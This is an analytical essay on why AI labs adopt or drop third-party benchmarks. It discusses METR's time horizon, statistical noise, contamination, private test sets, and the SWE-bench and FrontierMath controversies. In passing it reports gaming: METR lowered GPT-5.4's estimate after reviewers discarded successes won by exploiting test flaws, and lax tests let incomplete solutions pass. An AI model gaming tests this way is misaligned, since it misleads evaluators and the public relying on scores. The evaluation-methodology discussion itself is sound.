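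In May 2026, OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which covers how to test models rather than which dangers to test for, and offers no funding. It asks evaluators to state exactly what claim a result supports, how much computing power they allowed, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks. It recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. OpenAI also wants outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline using Codex.

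That last request could be self-serving in a comparison with a rival's model, since Codex is OpenAI's own product and tends to bring out the best in OpenAI's models. In a test for dangerous abilities, though, a better harness makes the model look more dangerous, which is not in OpenAI's commercial interest. OpenAI separates the two cases and says that a comparison between models needs a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses.

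### The argument for building what is in demand

Laboratories run tests that answer questions they already ask. This suggests that benchmark builders, whose time is limited, should start from those questions.

Laboratories generally want evaluations that help answer questions they already have. Anthropic, for example, had to judge whether its models could help with biological weapons, and the VCT gave it evidence. But laboratories don't necessarily want outsiders to answer their questions. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself. To judge whether the model could replace its researchers, it relied most on its own staff's experience of working with the model.

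It also used CoBench, an internal test in which the model gets a copy of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to diagnose a problem that engineers later solved. No outsider could have built that test, but outsiders have better prospects where they have something the laboratory lacks, such as SecureBio's virologists or Dyno's years of human results.

The questions laboratories want answered also change over time. Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research skill, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. A laboratory may settle a question before someone finishes building a benchmark for it. In biology, a new test for CB-2 would be more useful to Anthropic than another for CB-1.

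Benchmark builders have limited time. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, expected its grants for capability evaluations to last six months to two years and range from $0.2 million to $5 million. Some builders have more capacity than others. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size during 2025.

But limited time is also a reason not to duplicate existing benchmarks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested for known risks with prompts fixed in advance. Only two looked for unforeseen risks. With so many benchmarks available, Anthropic's complaint about supply makes sense only as a complaint about quality. A builder can address it with a harder or more realistic test of a familiar danger, but not with another list of harmful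 requests.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion depends on what the builder is trying to achieve, because the test most likely to be adopted may not be the one most likely to do any good. Suppose a test for a familiar danger has a 60% chance of adoption and, if adopted, a 10% chance of changing the laboratory's decision. Its overall chance of changing the decision is 6%. A test for a neglected danger might have only a 10% chance of adoption but a 70% chance of changing the decision if adopted, which gives 7%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown.

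The argument is sound for someone who mainly wants laboratories to use a benchmark, except that they should aim at the next question rather than the current one. It is only a useful starting point for someone who wants to change how laboratories behave.

### Whose interests demand reflects

One objection to building the evaluations laboratories want is that the public has different questions. A benchmark builder who followed laboratories' demand would have stopped measuring environmental impact just when many developers stopped reporting it.

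The objection is weaker for catastrophic risks, where laboratories can want the same evaluations that serve the public interest. A laboratory gains no customers by discovering that its model can help someone make a weapon, and the discovery may oblige it to pay for safeguards. Anthropic runs such tests anyway, and in 2025 it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the danger.

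Laboratories and governments can still disagree about how good the evidence has to be. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined whether Anthropic's tests justified that decision. A laboratory willing to act as a precaution can make do with a rough test, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model or allow its release might reasonably want a better one. The laboratory also decides which dangers get a threshold, so evaluators who build only what it wants are accepting its choice of dangers.

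Charitable funders and governments can pay for a benchmark that no laboratory has asked for, and outsiders can run it on any public model. The builder then has to find another way to make laboratories care about the result.

### Creating demand

Laboratories' demand for evaluations can also change. Jason Wei, a researcher who built several benchmarks that laboratories took up, once made one for histopathology, the study of diseased tissue under a microscope. It got 40 citations and no following outside medical image analysis. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei contrasts this with coding. OpenAI invested heavily in models that write code, and he believes many more people became interested in the subject after the success of Codex and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

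He advises expecting a small audience for a specialised benchmark, though he allows that it may grow once people see why the subject matters. In his example, however, successful products created the demand, not a benchmark. The example shows that a neglected subject can become popular, but gives an outside builder little idea of how to make that happen. It is also only one researcher's recollection of two very different fields.

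METR's time horizon is a better example of what outsiders can do. It expresses a model's ability as a length of time. METR gives models a set of tasks and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. If k is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

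Anthropic now quotes METR's measure when it writes about how fast AI is improving. OpenAI's playbook for evaluators cites it as a good example of a fixed setup for comparing models, because METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for each batch of results. When METR changed the tasks and software, it said so and retested models. OpenAI even repeats an unflattering result for its own GPT-5.4. METR first estimated about 13 hours for the model, but lowered this to about 6 after reviewers threw out successes the model got by exploiting flaws in the tests.

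The measure's unit probably explains much of its popularity. Readers can understand the difference between ten minutes of work and ten hours without knowing anything about the benchmark. People can also use a rising line either to advertise a company's progress or to warn the public about it.

A laboratory can quote a measure without relying on it, however. To judge whether AI was speeding up its own research, Anthropic's September 2026 card uses a modified version of a different outside measure, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmark scores into one number. Anthropic puts its internal results into the index, so its figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

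METR influenced that assessment more directly, by testing Mythos 5.1 for ten working days before release. One of its three tasks was to speed up the training of a small language model. The model did impressively on that task but fell short of experts on the other two, which required the most judgement. METR tentatively concluded that these abilities were not enough to automate AI research fully or accelerate it drastically, and Anthropic cited the findings as consistent with its own view.

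METR had also helped to create the need for this kind of testing. By its own account, it introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. Those policies contain the thresholds that laboratories now need evidence about. Introducing them was a far bigger undertaking than building a benchmark, and most benchmark builders lack the contacts and the staff to do the same. But it shows that outsiders can influence which questions laboratories ask, as well as how they answer them.

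## The design features that make a benchmark easy or hard to adopt

Laboratories may ignore a benchmark that is awkward to run or whose scores they don't trust, even when they want to measure what it tests. Several experienced researchers published advice on avoiding these problems before 2025. Most of it still sounds sensible, but some of the most popular benchmarks of 2025 don't follow it.

### Advice from before 2025

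Wei counts an evaluation as successful if researchers trust it and use it in papers that report breakthroughs. In his 2024 essay, he wrote that most unsuccessful ones have at least one of seven faults:

| Fault | Why it puts people off | Wei's example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Scores jump around between saved versions of the same model | GPQA, whose scores also change with the wording of the prompt |
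| Wrong official answers | People stop trusting the results | Natural Questions |
| Too much complexity | People don't understand the results | The first version of HELM |
| Too much work to run | Busy teams don't bother | BIG-Bench |
| Trivial tasks | A high score means nothing important | Recommending films and closing brackets, in BIG-Bench Hard |
| Faulty grading | One unfair mark can make a researcher give up on the test | None |
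| Early saturation | Models score so high that nobody can show a gain | GLUE and SuperGLUE |

Wei admired HELM, a broad set of tests from Stanford University, but thought it had far too many metrics and subsets. Every great evaluation he could think of had a single headline number. BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, was one of his favorites, but it took a long time to run. Teams also had to set up two kinds of software, because some tasks required the model to write an answer and others required the probabilities it gave to different answers.

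Design faults do not always prevent adoption. Wei himself helped make BIG-Bench Hard, and developers used it to evaluate Claude, Gemini and Llama even though its tasks include recommending films and closing brackets.

The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside drafted in 2022, covers many of the same topics. Hendrycks had helped build MMLU and MATH, two of the benchmarks on Wei's list of successes. He and Woodside argue that a benchmark's qualities multiply, so one serious weakness can ruin it. If a benchmark has five qualities, each with an independent 90% chance of satisfying its users, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If poor software lowers one of those chances to 10%, the total falls to about 7%.

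Recommended features include a standard metric, a single overall score, clean code, and figures for human performance and random guessing. Current models should score low at first, so that researchers can see room for progress. Some industry laboratories reportedly ban widely used software packages, for security or other reasons. An academic builder who uses a banned package could easily lose a laboratory's interest without finding out why.

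In *BetterBench* (2024), Reuel, Hardy and colleagues turned advice of this kind into a checklist of 46 criteria after speaking to more than 20 people, including model developers and policymakers. They gave each of 24 benchmarks 0, 5, 10 or 15 points per criterion, and consider an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design but only 6.1 for implementation, which includes working code and protection against contamination. Seventeen had no script for easily reproducing their original results. Fourteen gave no measure of uncertainty and did not test the same model more than once.

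On a checklist of benchmark quality, MMLU scored lowest, with 5.5, and GPQA scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. A low score on the checklist doesn't prevent adoption, but the checklist gives a contact address the same weight as a measure of uncertainty, and MMLU is very easy to run.

*BetterBench* can't show how often poor implementation keeps benchmarks from being adopted, because it prioritized benchmarks already in common use. Those that went unused because nobody could get the code to work would mostly be missing from its sample.

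### Size and noise

Wei recommends that a benchmark have at least 1,000 examples, and the Center for AI Safety recommends a few thousand, but AIME 2025, the most featured benchmark of 2025, has 30.

The usual way to express the resulting uncertainty is the standard error. It measures how far a score typically strays from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

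Here p is the model's score as a proportion and n is the number of independent tasks. At a score of 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 tasks and 9.1 points for 30. About 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true success rate, so a model that would solve half of all such tasks could easily score anywhere from 32% to 68% on a 30-task test, but would rarely score outside 47% to 53% on a 1,000-task test.

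Humanity's Last Exam reports margins of this kind. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on its 2,500 questions, with a margin of 1.7 points. That margin is 1.96 times the standard error, which the formula puts at 0.87 points.

Developers can run a short test many times and average the results, but this removes only part of the noise. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 15 problems and a 10% chance of solving each of the other 15. Its expected score is 50%. With k runs, the formula becomes:

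standard error = √(B / n + W / (n × k))

B measures how much the model's chance of success varies from problem to problem, and W measures how much its results vary between attempts at the same problem. Here B is 0.16 and W is 0.09. A single run has a standard error of 9.1 points, as before. A hundred runs reduce it to 7.3 points, and even a million would not reduce it noticeably further. The remaining uncertainty comes from having only 30 problems, which might happen to be unusually easy or hard for the model.

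Repeated runs are enough if a laboratory only wants to know how well its model does on these particular 30 problems. But readers of an announcement will usually take the score as a measure of mathematical ability, and the choice of problems matters a great deal for that.

The Center for AI Safety based its recommendation on being able to detect a 1% improvement. Whether a few thousand questions are enough depends on which models are compared. If two unrelated models each score about 50% on 3,000 questions and their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so a one-point lead means very little. If two versions of one model are compared, and one is right and the other wrong on only 5% of the questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, so a one-point gain is unlikely to be chance. A benchmark can therefore be precise enough for a laboratory to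 track its own progress but too noisy to rank its model against a close rival.

AIME 2025 is popular, presumably because it does well on most of Wei's other points. The problems come from a real competition, so people understand what a good score means. Every answer is a whole number, which makes grading trivial. The test is also short enough to run repeatedly. These advantages seem to have mattered more for adoption than the test's serious statistical weakness.

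### Complexity, cost and updates

Complexity matters less if users can ignore it. METR fits a curve to calculate a model's time horizon, but readers see only a length of time. Wei's preference for a single number has therefore held up better than his general warning about complexity.

His claim that a benchmark won't catch on if it takes too much work now looks too strong. Baack and colleagues found that during 2025, developers featured mathematics, coding and general reasoning less often, and agentic abilities (planning and using tools over many steps) more often. All twelve strategic planning benchmarks in the study came out that year. Tests like these usually need far more software than a list of questions does, but laboratories accept the work because they want to sell the ability.

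The work of running a benchmark still discourages smaller teams. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes running a demanding coding benchmark through Harbor, an existing framework, to produce scores for the center's public table. The team had to fix several problems in Harbor during its first large runs, and it contributed those fixes to the project, so the next user should have less to do. It also checked its setup by reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4, and it documented its hardware, which can affect the results of coding tests.

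Benchmark builders can also run the evaluations themselves. Wei usually offers to run his on other people's models, hoping that those whose models do well will promote the test. The drawback is that a laboratory whose model does badly doesn't have this reason to promote it.

Hendrycks and Woodside advised against using human judges because they are expensive and academics need ethical approval to use them. Chatbot Arena relies on human judges and became popular anyway, perhaps because the site collects the votes and developers don't have to recruit anyone. Wei values its single score for general prompts but points out that nobody knows exactly how much voters reward style over correctness.

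Hendrycks and Woodside also advised against frequent updates, because scores from different versions are hard to compare. Yet several of the favorite benchmarks of 2025 change regularly. The AIME competition has new problems every year, and LiveCodeBench's maintainers keep changing its tasks. These changes did make comparison harder. Some announcements gave a LiveCodeBench score without a date, so Baack and colleagues had to work out the version from footnotes and the model's release date.

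### Saturation and contamination

Builders accept the work of updating a benchmark because a fixed one can lose its value quickly. One reason is saturation, when leading models score so high that the test no longer separates them. MMLU was saturated by 2025, with the best models above 90%. In the study by Baack and colleagues, it still ranked sixth among open-weight models but only 35th among closed ones. Fashion may partly explain the difference, but developers with the strongest models also had the least to gain from reporting MMLU.

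A benchmark can now saturate before it has had time to spread. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Baack and colleagues put the usual wait between submission to a major AI conference and publication at five to six months. A builder who waits until publication to release a new benchmark could miss much of its useful life.

An extremely hard benchmark takes longer to saturate, but small changes in a score near zero are weak evidence of progress because a few correct answers may be lucky guesses. Hendrycks and Woodside suggest that builders include a simple baseline method in their original paper, along with an improved one that scores higher. The higher score shows that progress is possible, and by running both methods the builders also learn how annoying the benchmark is to use.

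The other reason is contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data, which can happen without cheating. Wei explains that once a test becomes popular, people copy examples into research papers and online discussions, which developers then collect as training data. The model may then reproduce an answer from that data instead of working it out.

Contamination makes a benchmark's scores less informative, but it probably deters laboratories less than one might expect, because it tends to raise the scores they announce. It harms customers, outside researchers, and any of the laboratory's own staff who need an accurate result.

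Builders can help keep their tasks out of training data with little effort. *BetterBench* recommends encrypting the tasks or adding a unique string of characters that lets developers find and remove them, though the string works only if developers search for it. Only a few of the benchmarks in the study had either protection.

### Whether quality decides adoption

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark to stay popular despite serious criticism. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, describes how FutureHouse checked the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches research papers. Published research contradicted roughly three in ten of the official answers and supported about half. The remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

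The selection process probably made the errors more common. The Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and their many contributors rejected questions that leading models could answer (*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, 2026). This removes easy questions, but a question with a wrong official answer also looks difficult, because a model that answers it correctly gets no credit.

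Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers, and models can answer 80% of the 950 sound ones. Removing the questions that models answer correctly leaves 190 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers can then remove some of the faulty questions, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

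Scale AI later reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions itself and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, which is lower than FutureHouse's estimate but still high for an exam.

Baack and colleagues conclude that criticism seems to have little effect on popularity, because most of the exam's mentions in 2025 announcements came after FutureHouse's review. The review didn't stop developers from featuring the benchmark. But the exam was new that year, so mentions would normally have increased as more developers noticed it. The announcements don't show whether an even larger share would have come later without the review.

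Developers also had a reasonable excuse. The questions FutureHouse found to be contradicted make up less than 4% of the exam, although FutureHouse did not check the mathematics questions, which make up 41%. The best model in the published results got only about a quarter of the questions right, so wrong official answers were not yet what held scores down.

OpenAI's treatment of SWE-bench Pro is the best evidence that a benchmark's quality can affect its adoption. In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, an older coding benchmark, and recommended SWE-bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

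An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times before a researcher made the final decision, and 200 tasks (27.4% of the public tasks) were found to be broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

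Some tests checked for details that were not in the instructions, so working solutions failed. Some instructions left out requirements, and others pointed the model towards the wrong behavior. Other tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

The best score, 80.3%, means passing about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some of these passes could be due to lax tests, and others to lucky guesses or memorization of the original code, none of which reflects the coding skill the benchmark was supposed to measure.

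OpenAI publicly abandoned the benchmark because of its flaws, but had recommended it only five months earlier, when most of those flaws must already have been there. By the time of the audit, models were also scoring so high that the benchmark would soon have been of little use anyway. The retraction doesn't show whether other laboratories, such as Anthropic or Google, stopped reporting the scores.

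The two cases may be less contradictory than they look, because a benchmark's errors matter more as models improve. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, they cause only a small share of the marks lost by a model that gets half of the questions wrong, but most of those lost by a model that gets only 2% wrong. Wei stopped using Natural Questions because, when GPT-4 disagreed with an official answer, the official answer was more likely to be wrong.

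On this evidence, a benchmark's quality has little influence on whether laboratories adopt it, and perhaps more on how long they keep it. Quality could matter more for adoption as audits get easier. OpenAI says AI agents can now find flaws that were recently hard for people to find at scale, so a laboratory could check a benchmark before recommending it.

### Private test sets

The strongest protection against contamination is a private test set, which the builders withhold from laboratories and the public. A model can't memorise tasks that were never in its training data. But Wei warns that hidden tests add "a lot of friction".

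A laboratory can download a public benchmark's tasks and test every new version of a model itself. To use a private benchmark, it typically has to contact the builders, give them access to the model and wait for a score. This makes the benchmark much less useful during training and is awkward for a laboratory that doesn't want outsiders to see an unreleased model.

The laboratory and the benchmark's builders have to trust each other. The laboratory must believe that the builders run the test competently and treat its rivals the same way. If the builders test the model through the laboratory's online service, their questions pass through its computers, and they must trust the laboratory not to keep them.

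When a benchmark's questions are private, outsiders have to trust its builders about their quality. FutureHouse could check the chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro, only because the material was public. If three in ten answers in a private set were wrong, outsiders might never find out. Builders could reduce this risk by letting independent experts inspect the tasks in confidence, though each extra reader makes a leak more likely.

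Wei favors giving a benchmark both a public and a private set, a compromise that Chris Manning, a computer scientist at Stanford, suggested to him. Laboratories use the public set freely, and the builders watch for models that do much worse on the private one. Humanity's Last Exam has both. Its makers also separately list models that came out after the benchmark's public launch, since their developers could have seen the questions.

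Comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions works only if the private set is large enough. If a benchmark has 2,500 public questions and 500 private ones of equal difficulty, and a model scores about 25%, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 2.1 points. A gap of less than about four points could therefore be due to chance. If the private questions happen to be harder, even a model that wasn't trained on the public questions will show a gap.

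It is also unclear whether private tests would give customers a better idea of which model to use. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this with a simulation of six imaginary AI companies, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers, along with funders, a regulator and the media. Over 40 simulated months, the companies decide how to spend their money, partly in response to benchmark scores.

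Each company's model has an ability level in each of six areas, such as reasoning, knowledge and safety. A benchmark score is a weighted average of these abilities plus random noise, and the published score never goes down. Customer satisfaction is a different weighted average, because customers don't need exactly what the benchmarks test. The researchers measured the gap between each score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs most closely matched the benchmark.

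The simulation was run with entirely public benchmarks and again with entirely private ones. When language models made the companies' decisions, making the benchmarks private narrowed the gap on ten of them and widened it on three, which covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When the companies followed fixed rules instead, the gap narrowed on nine and widened on four.

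The widening comes from assuming that the private tasks depend on the six abilities in slightly different proportions from the public ones. In a simplified version of the clinical benchmark, suppose the public tasks depend 65% on knowledge and 35% on reasoning, and a model has 50 points for knowledge and 80 for reasoning. Its public score is 0.65 × 50 + 0.35 × 80 = 60.5. If the private tasks depend equally on both, its private score is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 80 = 65. The score is 4.5 points higher even though the model is no better at medicine and its users are no happier.

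When the researchers made the private and public weights identical, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the version with fixed rules, the change in weights accounted for at least 93% of the effect, and privacy made almost no difference to what the companies built. The result is therefore much more about how benchmark builders choose their hidden tasks than about whether secrecy makes companies behave better.

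Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as a way of generating hypotheses, and it is not evidence about real laboratories. It also leaves out the main obstacle to private tests, which is that companies can refuse to take them, because every simulated company takes every test. Still, it suggests that builders who want a private set should write all their tasks first and then choose at random which ones to hide, so that both sets test the same mix of abilities.

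## Involving laboratories early, and the risk to independence

Before finishing a benchmark, its builder can ask a laboratory which tests it lacks or which software its engineers refuse to install. The usual argument for asking is that even light contact with a leading laboratory, such as letting its staff try a draft, makes it more likely to use the finished benchmark. But the laboratory then has a say in a test of its own product. OpenAI played a large part in two of the best-known benchmarks of recent years, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. Both turned out to contain many faulty tasks, but only FrontierMath led to a public dispute about independence.

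### What early involvement consists of

The easiest step is to talk with the people who run a laboratory's evaluations. Asking them which decision they will soon have to make without a good test is more useful than asking whether they would use the benchmark, because they may say yes just to be polite. The answer can also keep the builder from working on a question that the laboratory has already settled, as Anthropic had with CB-1.

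Next, the builder can try draft tasks on current models to see whether the tasks are far too easy or far too hard. A public model is enough for this, but a laboratory willing to run the drafts on an unreleased model can give a better idea of how long the benchmark will stay useful.

Trying draft questions on only one laboratory's models can bias a benchmark against that laboratory. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, includes some questions because GPT-3 answered them wrongly, which put GPT-3's descendants at a disadvantage. To take an extreme case, suppose two equally good models each fail 40% of the candidate questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the builder keeps only the questions that model A failed, A will score close to zero and B about 60%. Using models from several laboratories spreads the disadvantage more fairly.

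Format and cost are also worth settling early, since reformatting 20 tasks takes an afternoon but reformatting 2,000 may take months. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, each attempt costs $2, and the laboratory makes five attempts at each task. Testing one model once costs $5,000, which a frontier laboratory can easily afford. But testing 30 versions during training costs $150,000, so the staff may prefer a 100-task subset, which would cost $30,000 for all 30 versions. The builder won't know whether they need the subset without talking to them.

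It also helps to find a manager who will ask for the results. Wei considers a manager's interest one of the best incentives for researchers to run a benchmark. While at Google, he built MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, with Dipanjan Das from another team. Wei says he chose Das because Das was fun to work with, not to promote the benchmark. But he thinks Das liked it, and it became fairly popular in Das's team. Developers later used MGSM to evaluate Claude and Gemini, and OpenAI included it in its collection of simple tests.

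An outsider can't easily copy this, because Wei already worked at Google. Having a friendly manager there also doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI used MGSM. The realistic equivalent for an outsider is probably an evaluation lead who agrees in advance to include the score in a regular internal report.

Finally, the builder can offer to run the test, which spares the laboratory most of the work. An early offer also gives both sides time to agree on access to an unreleased model. Without such an agreement, the builder's results may arrive after the laboratory announces the model, when it has less use for them.

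Wei noticed that each successful benchmark had a major paper claiming a victory on it, such as the paper on Google's mathematics model Minerva, which did well on MATH. A benchmark builder might therefore look for a team that is about to release a model with the right strengths. But this can compromise the benchmark's independence, because a builder who needs a particular model to do well has a reason to write tasks that suit it.

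### Other people to consult

Subject experts, as well as laboratories, know what a benchmark should measure. Wei thinks a test in a specialised subject such as medicine or law should above all fit what experts in that field value. Experts are also increasingly needed to write the questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as models improve, only the hardest tasks still show differences between them, and that few people can write such tasks. A good author has to know the field, judge cases that no rulebook covers, and understand how models fail.

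As evidence that expert judgement is scarce, they use pay data for more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. The professionals earned more per hour on micro1's tasks than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, qualifications and experience. Hard questions are probably expensive, although micro1 has a commercial interest in the idea that expert judgement is scarce, and the tasks included training work as well as evaluation.

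Governments and customers rely on scores from benchmarks they did not help design. A regulator can tell a benchmark's builder how strong the evidence must be before the regulator would act on a result. A hospital can say which mistakes would stop it from buying a model, and these may have little to do with the average score. For tests of bias or offensive content, the builder also has to decide whose judgement of a bad answer counts. Reviewers who share one background may agree and still miss what offends other people, so people from the affected groups should help write the marking rules.

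Getting outside advice takes time, and the builder of a coding benchmark that saturates in eight months can't wait a year for a committee. But the advice gives the builder some protection against a laboratory's influence. If a laboratory says that nobody needs a privacy test, for instance, the builder can compare that with what hospitals and regulators have said.

### SWE-bench Verified

Each task in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the code of a real software project and a report of a bug that programmers later fixed. Hidden tests then check whether the model fixed the bug without breaking anything else.

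OpenAI had a safety reason to care about SWE-bench. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company used the benchmark as one of several measures of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI found that some tasks were impossible, so low scores could make a model look safer than it was. In one task, the model gets a bug report about a program that ignores a certain setting. To pass, it has to add a warning about that setting in the exact words the original programmers chose in a discussion it can't see.

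The company hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 tasks. Three people reviewed each task, and one serious complaint was enough to remove it. They flagged unclear instructions in 38.3% of tasks and unfair tests in 61.1%. In all, the process removed 68.3% of the tasks.

A rule this strict also removes sound tasks. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 15% of sound tasks, and they err independently, at least one of them will object to about 39% of sound tasks (1 − 0.85³). OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too severe and said it preferred to be confident about the remaining tasks.

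OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators published the 500 chosen tasks together on 13 August 2024, and two of the creators, Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, co-wrote the announcement. The two teams had also built a new harness that runs each task in its own sealed software environment, which made the benchmark easier and more reliable to run.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version, up from 16% on the old one with the same harness. Some suspicion is reasonable when a laboratory revises a test and its own model's score doubles. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks. About 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, compared with 9% of the new set. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the reviewers had removed impossible tasks rather than just hard ones.

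The scores also give a rough check on how many of the discarded tasks were impossible. The reviewers kept about 32 of every 100 original tasks. GPT-4o solved a third of those, or between 10 and 11, but it had solved 16 of the original 100, so it must have solved about five of the 68 discarded tasks, or 8%. The reviewers did discard some workable tasks, but most of what they removed was much harder to pass than what they kept. OpenAI published all the reviewers' labels, so other researchers could check the selection.

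Rival laboratories adopted the new version even though a competitor had chosen its tasks. OpenAI later described it as a standard metric in frontier releases. The 2025 announcements support this, since it ranked fifth among both Western and Chinese developers. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, the programmer Willison (2026) called SWE-bench one of the benchmarks that laboratories love to list.

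OpenAI's involvement may have helped its revision of SWE-bench win support, but SWE-bench was already one of the most popular coding benchmarks, and the revision improved its tasks and harness. Rival laboratories might have welcomed the same improvements from a university that could afford to pay 93 developers.

Laboratories that agreed on the tasks still ran them differently. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably on their computers. A model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%, but it would score 71.6% on the full set if it failed the other 23. The real effect is probably much smaller, because Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks itself and calculated that this would change GPT-5 mini's score on the official leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. Anthropic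 later ran all 500 tasks, but it averaged Opus 4.5's results over five runs and Opus 4.6's over 25, and turned reasoning on for the newer model.

The original SWE-bench team kept some control by running its own leaderboards, including one that gives every model the same simple tools. When the team re-ran the benchmark on current models in February 2026, Willison welcomed the results because they didn't come from the laboratories.

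A few days later, on 23 February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

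The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark even if every task outside the audit was sound. A model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, so the best models had little room left to improve by solving sound tasks. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contained errors, and it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

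The audit also found contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the tasks, and each model reproduced details of at least some tasks or solutions. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 produced the original programmers' exact fix.

By then OpenAI had co-authored the benchmark, used it and audited it, and it could decide when to look for faults. The 2024 announcement had named two of SWE-bench's original authors, but the withdrawal carried only OpenAI's name. A rival could fairly ask whether OpenAI would have been as thorough with a test on which its models were pulling ahead. However, OpenAI published detailed examples that anyone could check, including embarrassing ones from its own model. It had also paid for two large reviews that few academic groups could afford.

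OpenAI recommended Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro, although it had no announced part in designing the benchmark. It retracted the recommendation on 8 July 2026, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. A laboratory's endorsement can bring a benchmark attention, but it doesn't commit the laboratory to anything.

### FrontierMath

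OpenAI's role in SWE-bench Verified was public from the first day, but its role in FrontierMath became public in stages, with the most important facts coming last.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains how OpenAI came to fund the benchmark. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

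The contract also barred Epoch AI from revealing who was paying without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December. It then named OpenAI in the paper, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions. It disclosed this only after people began to complain.

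Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI was responsible for this, because its contract would have allowed it to tell them that much. Some who might have refused to help a laboratory improve its models never got the chance to decide. Others had assumed that no laboratory could see the problems.

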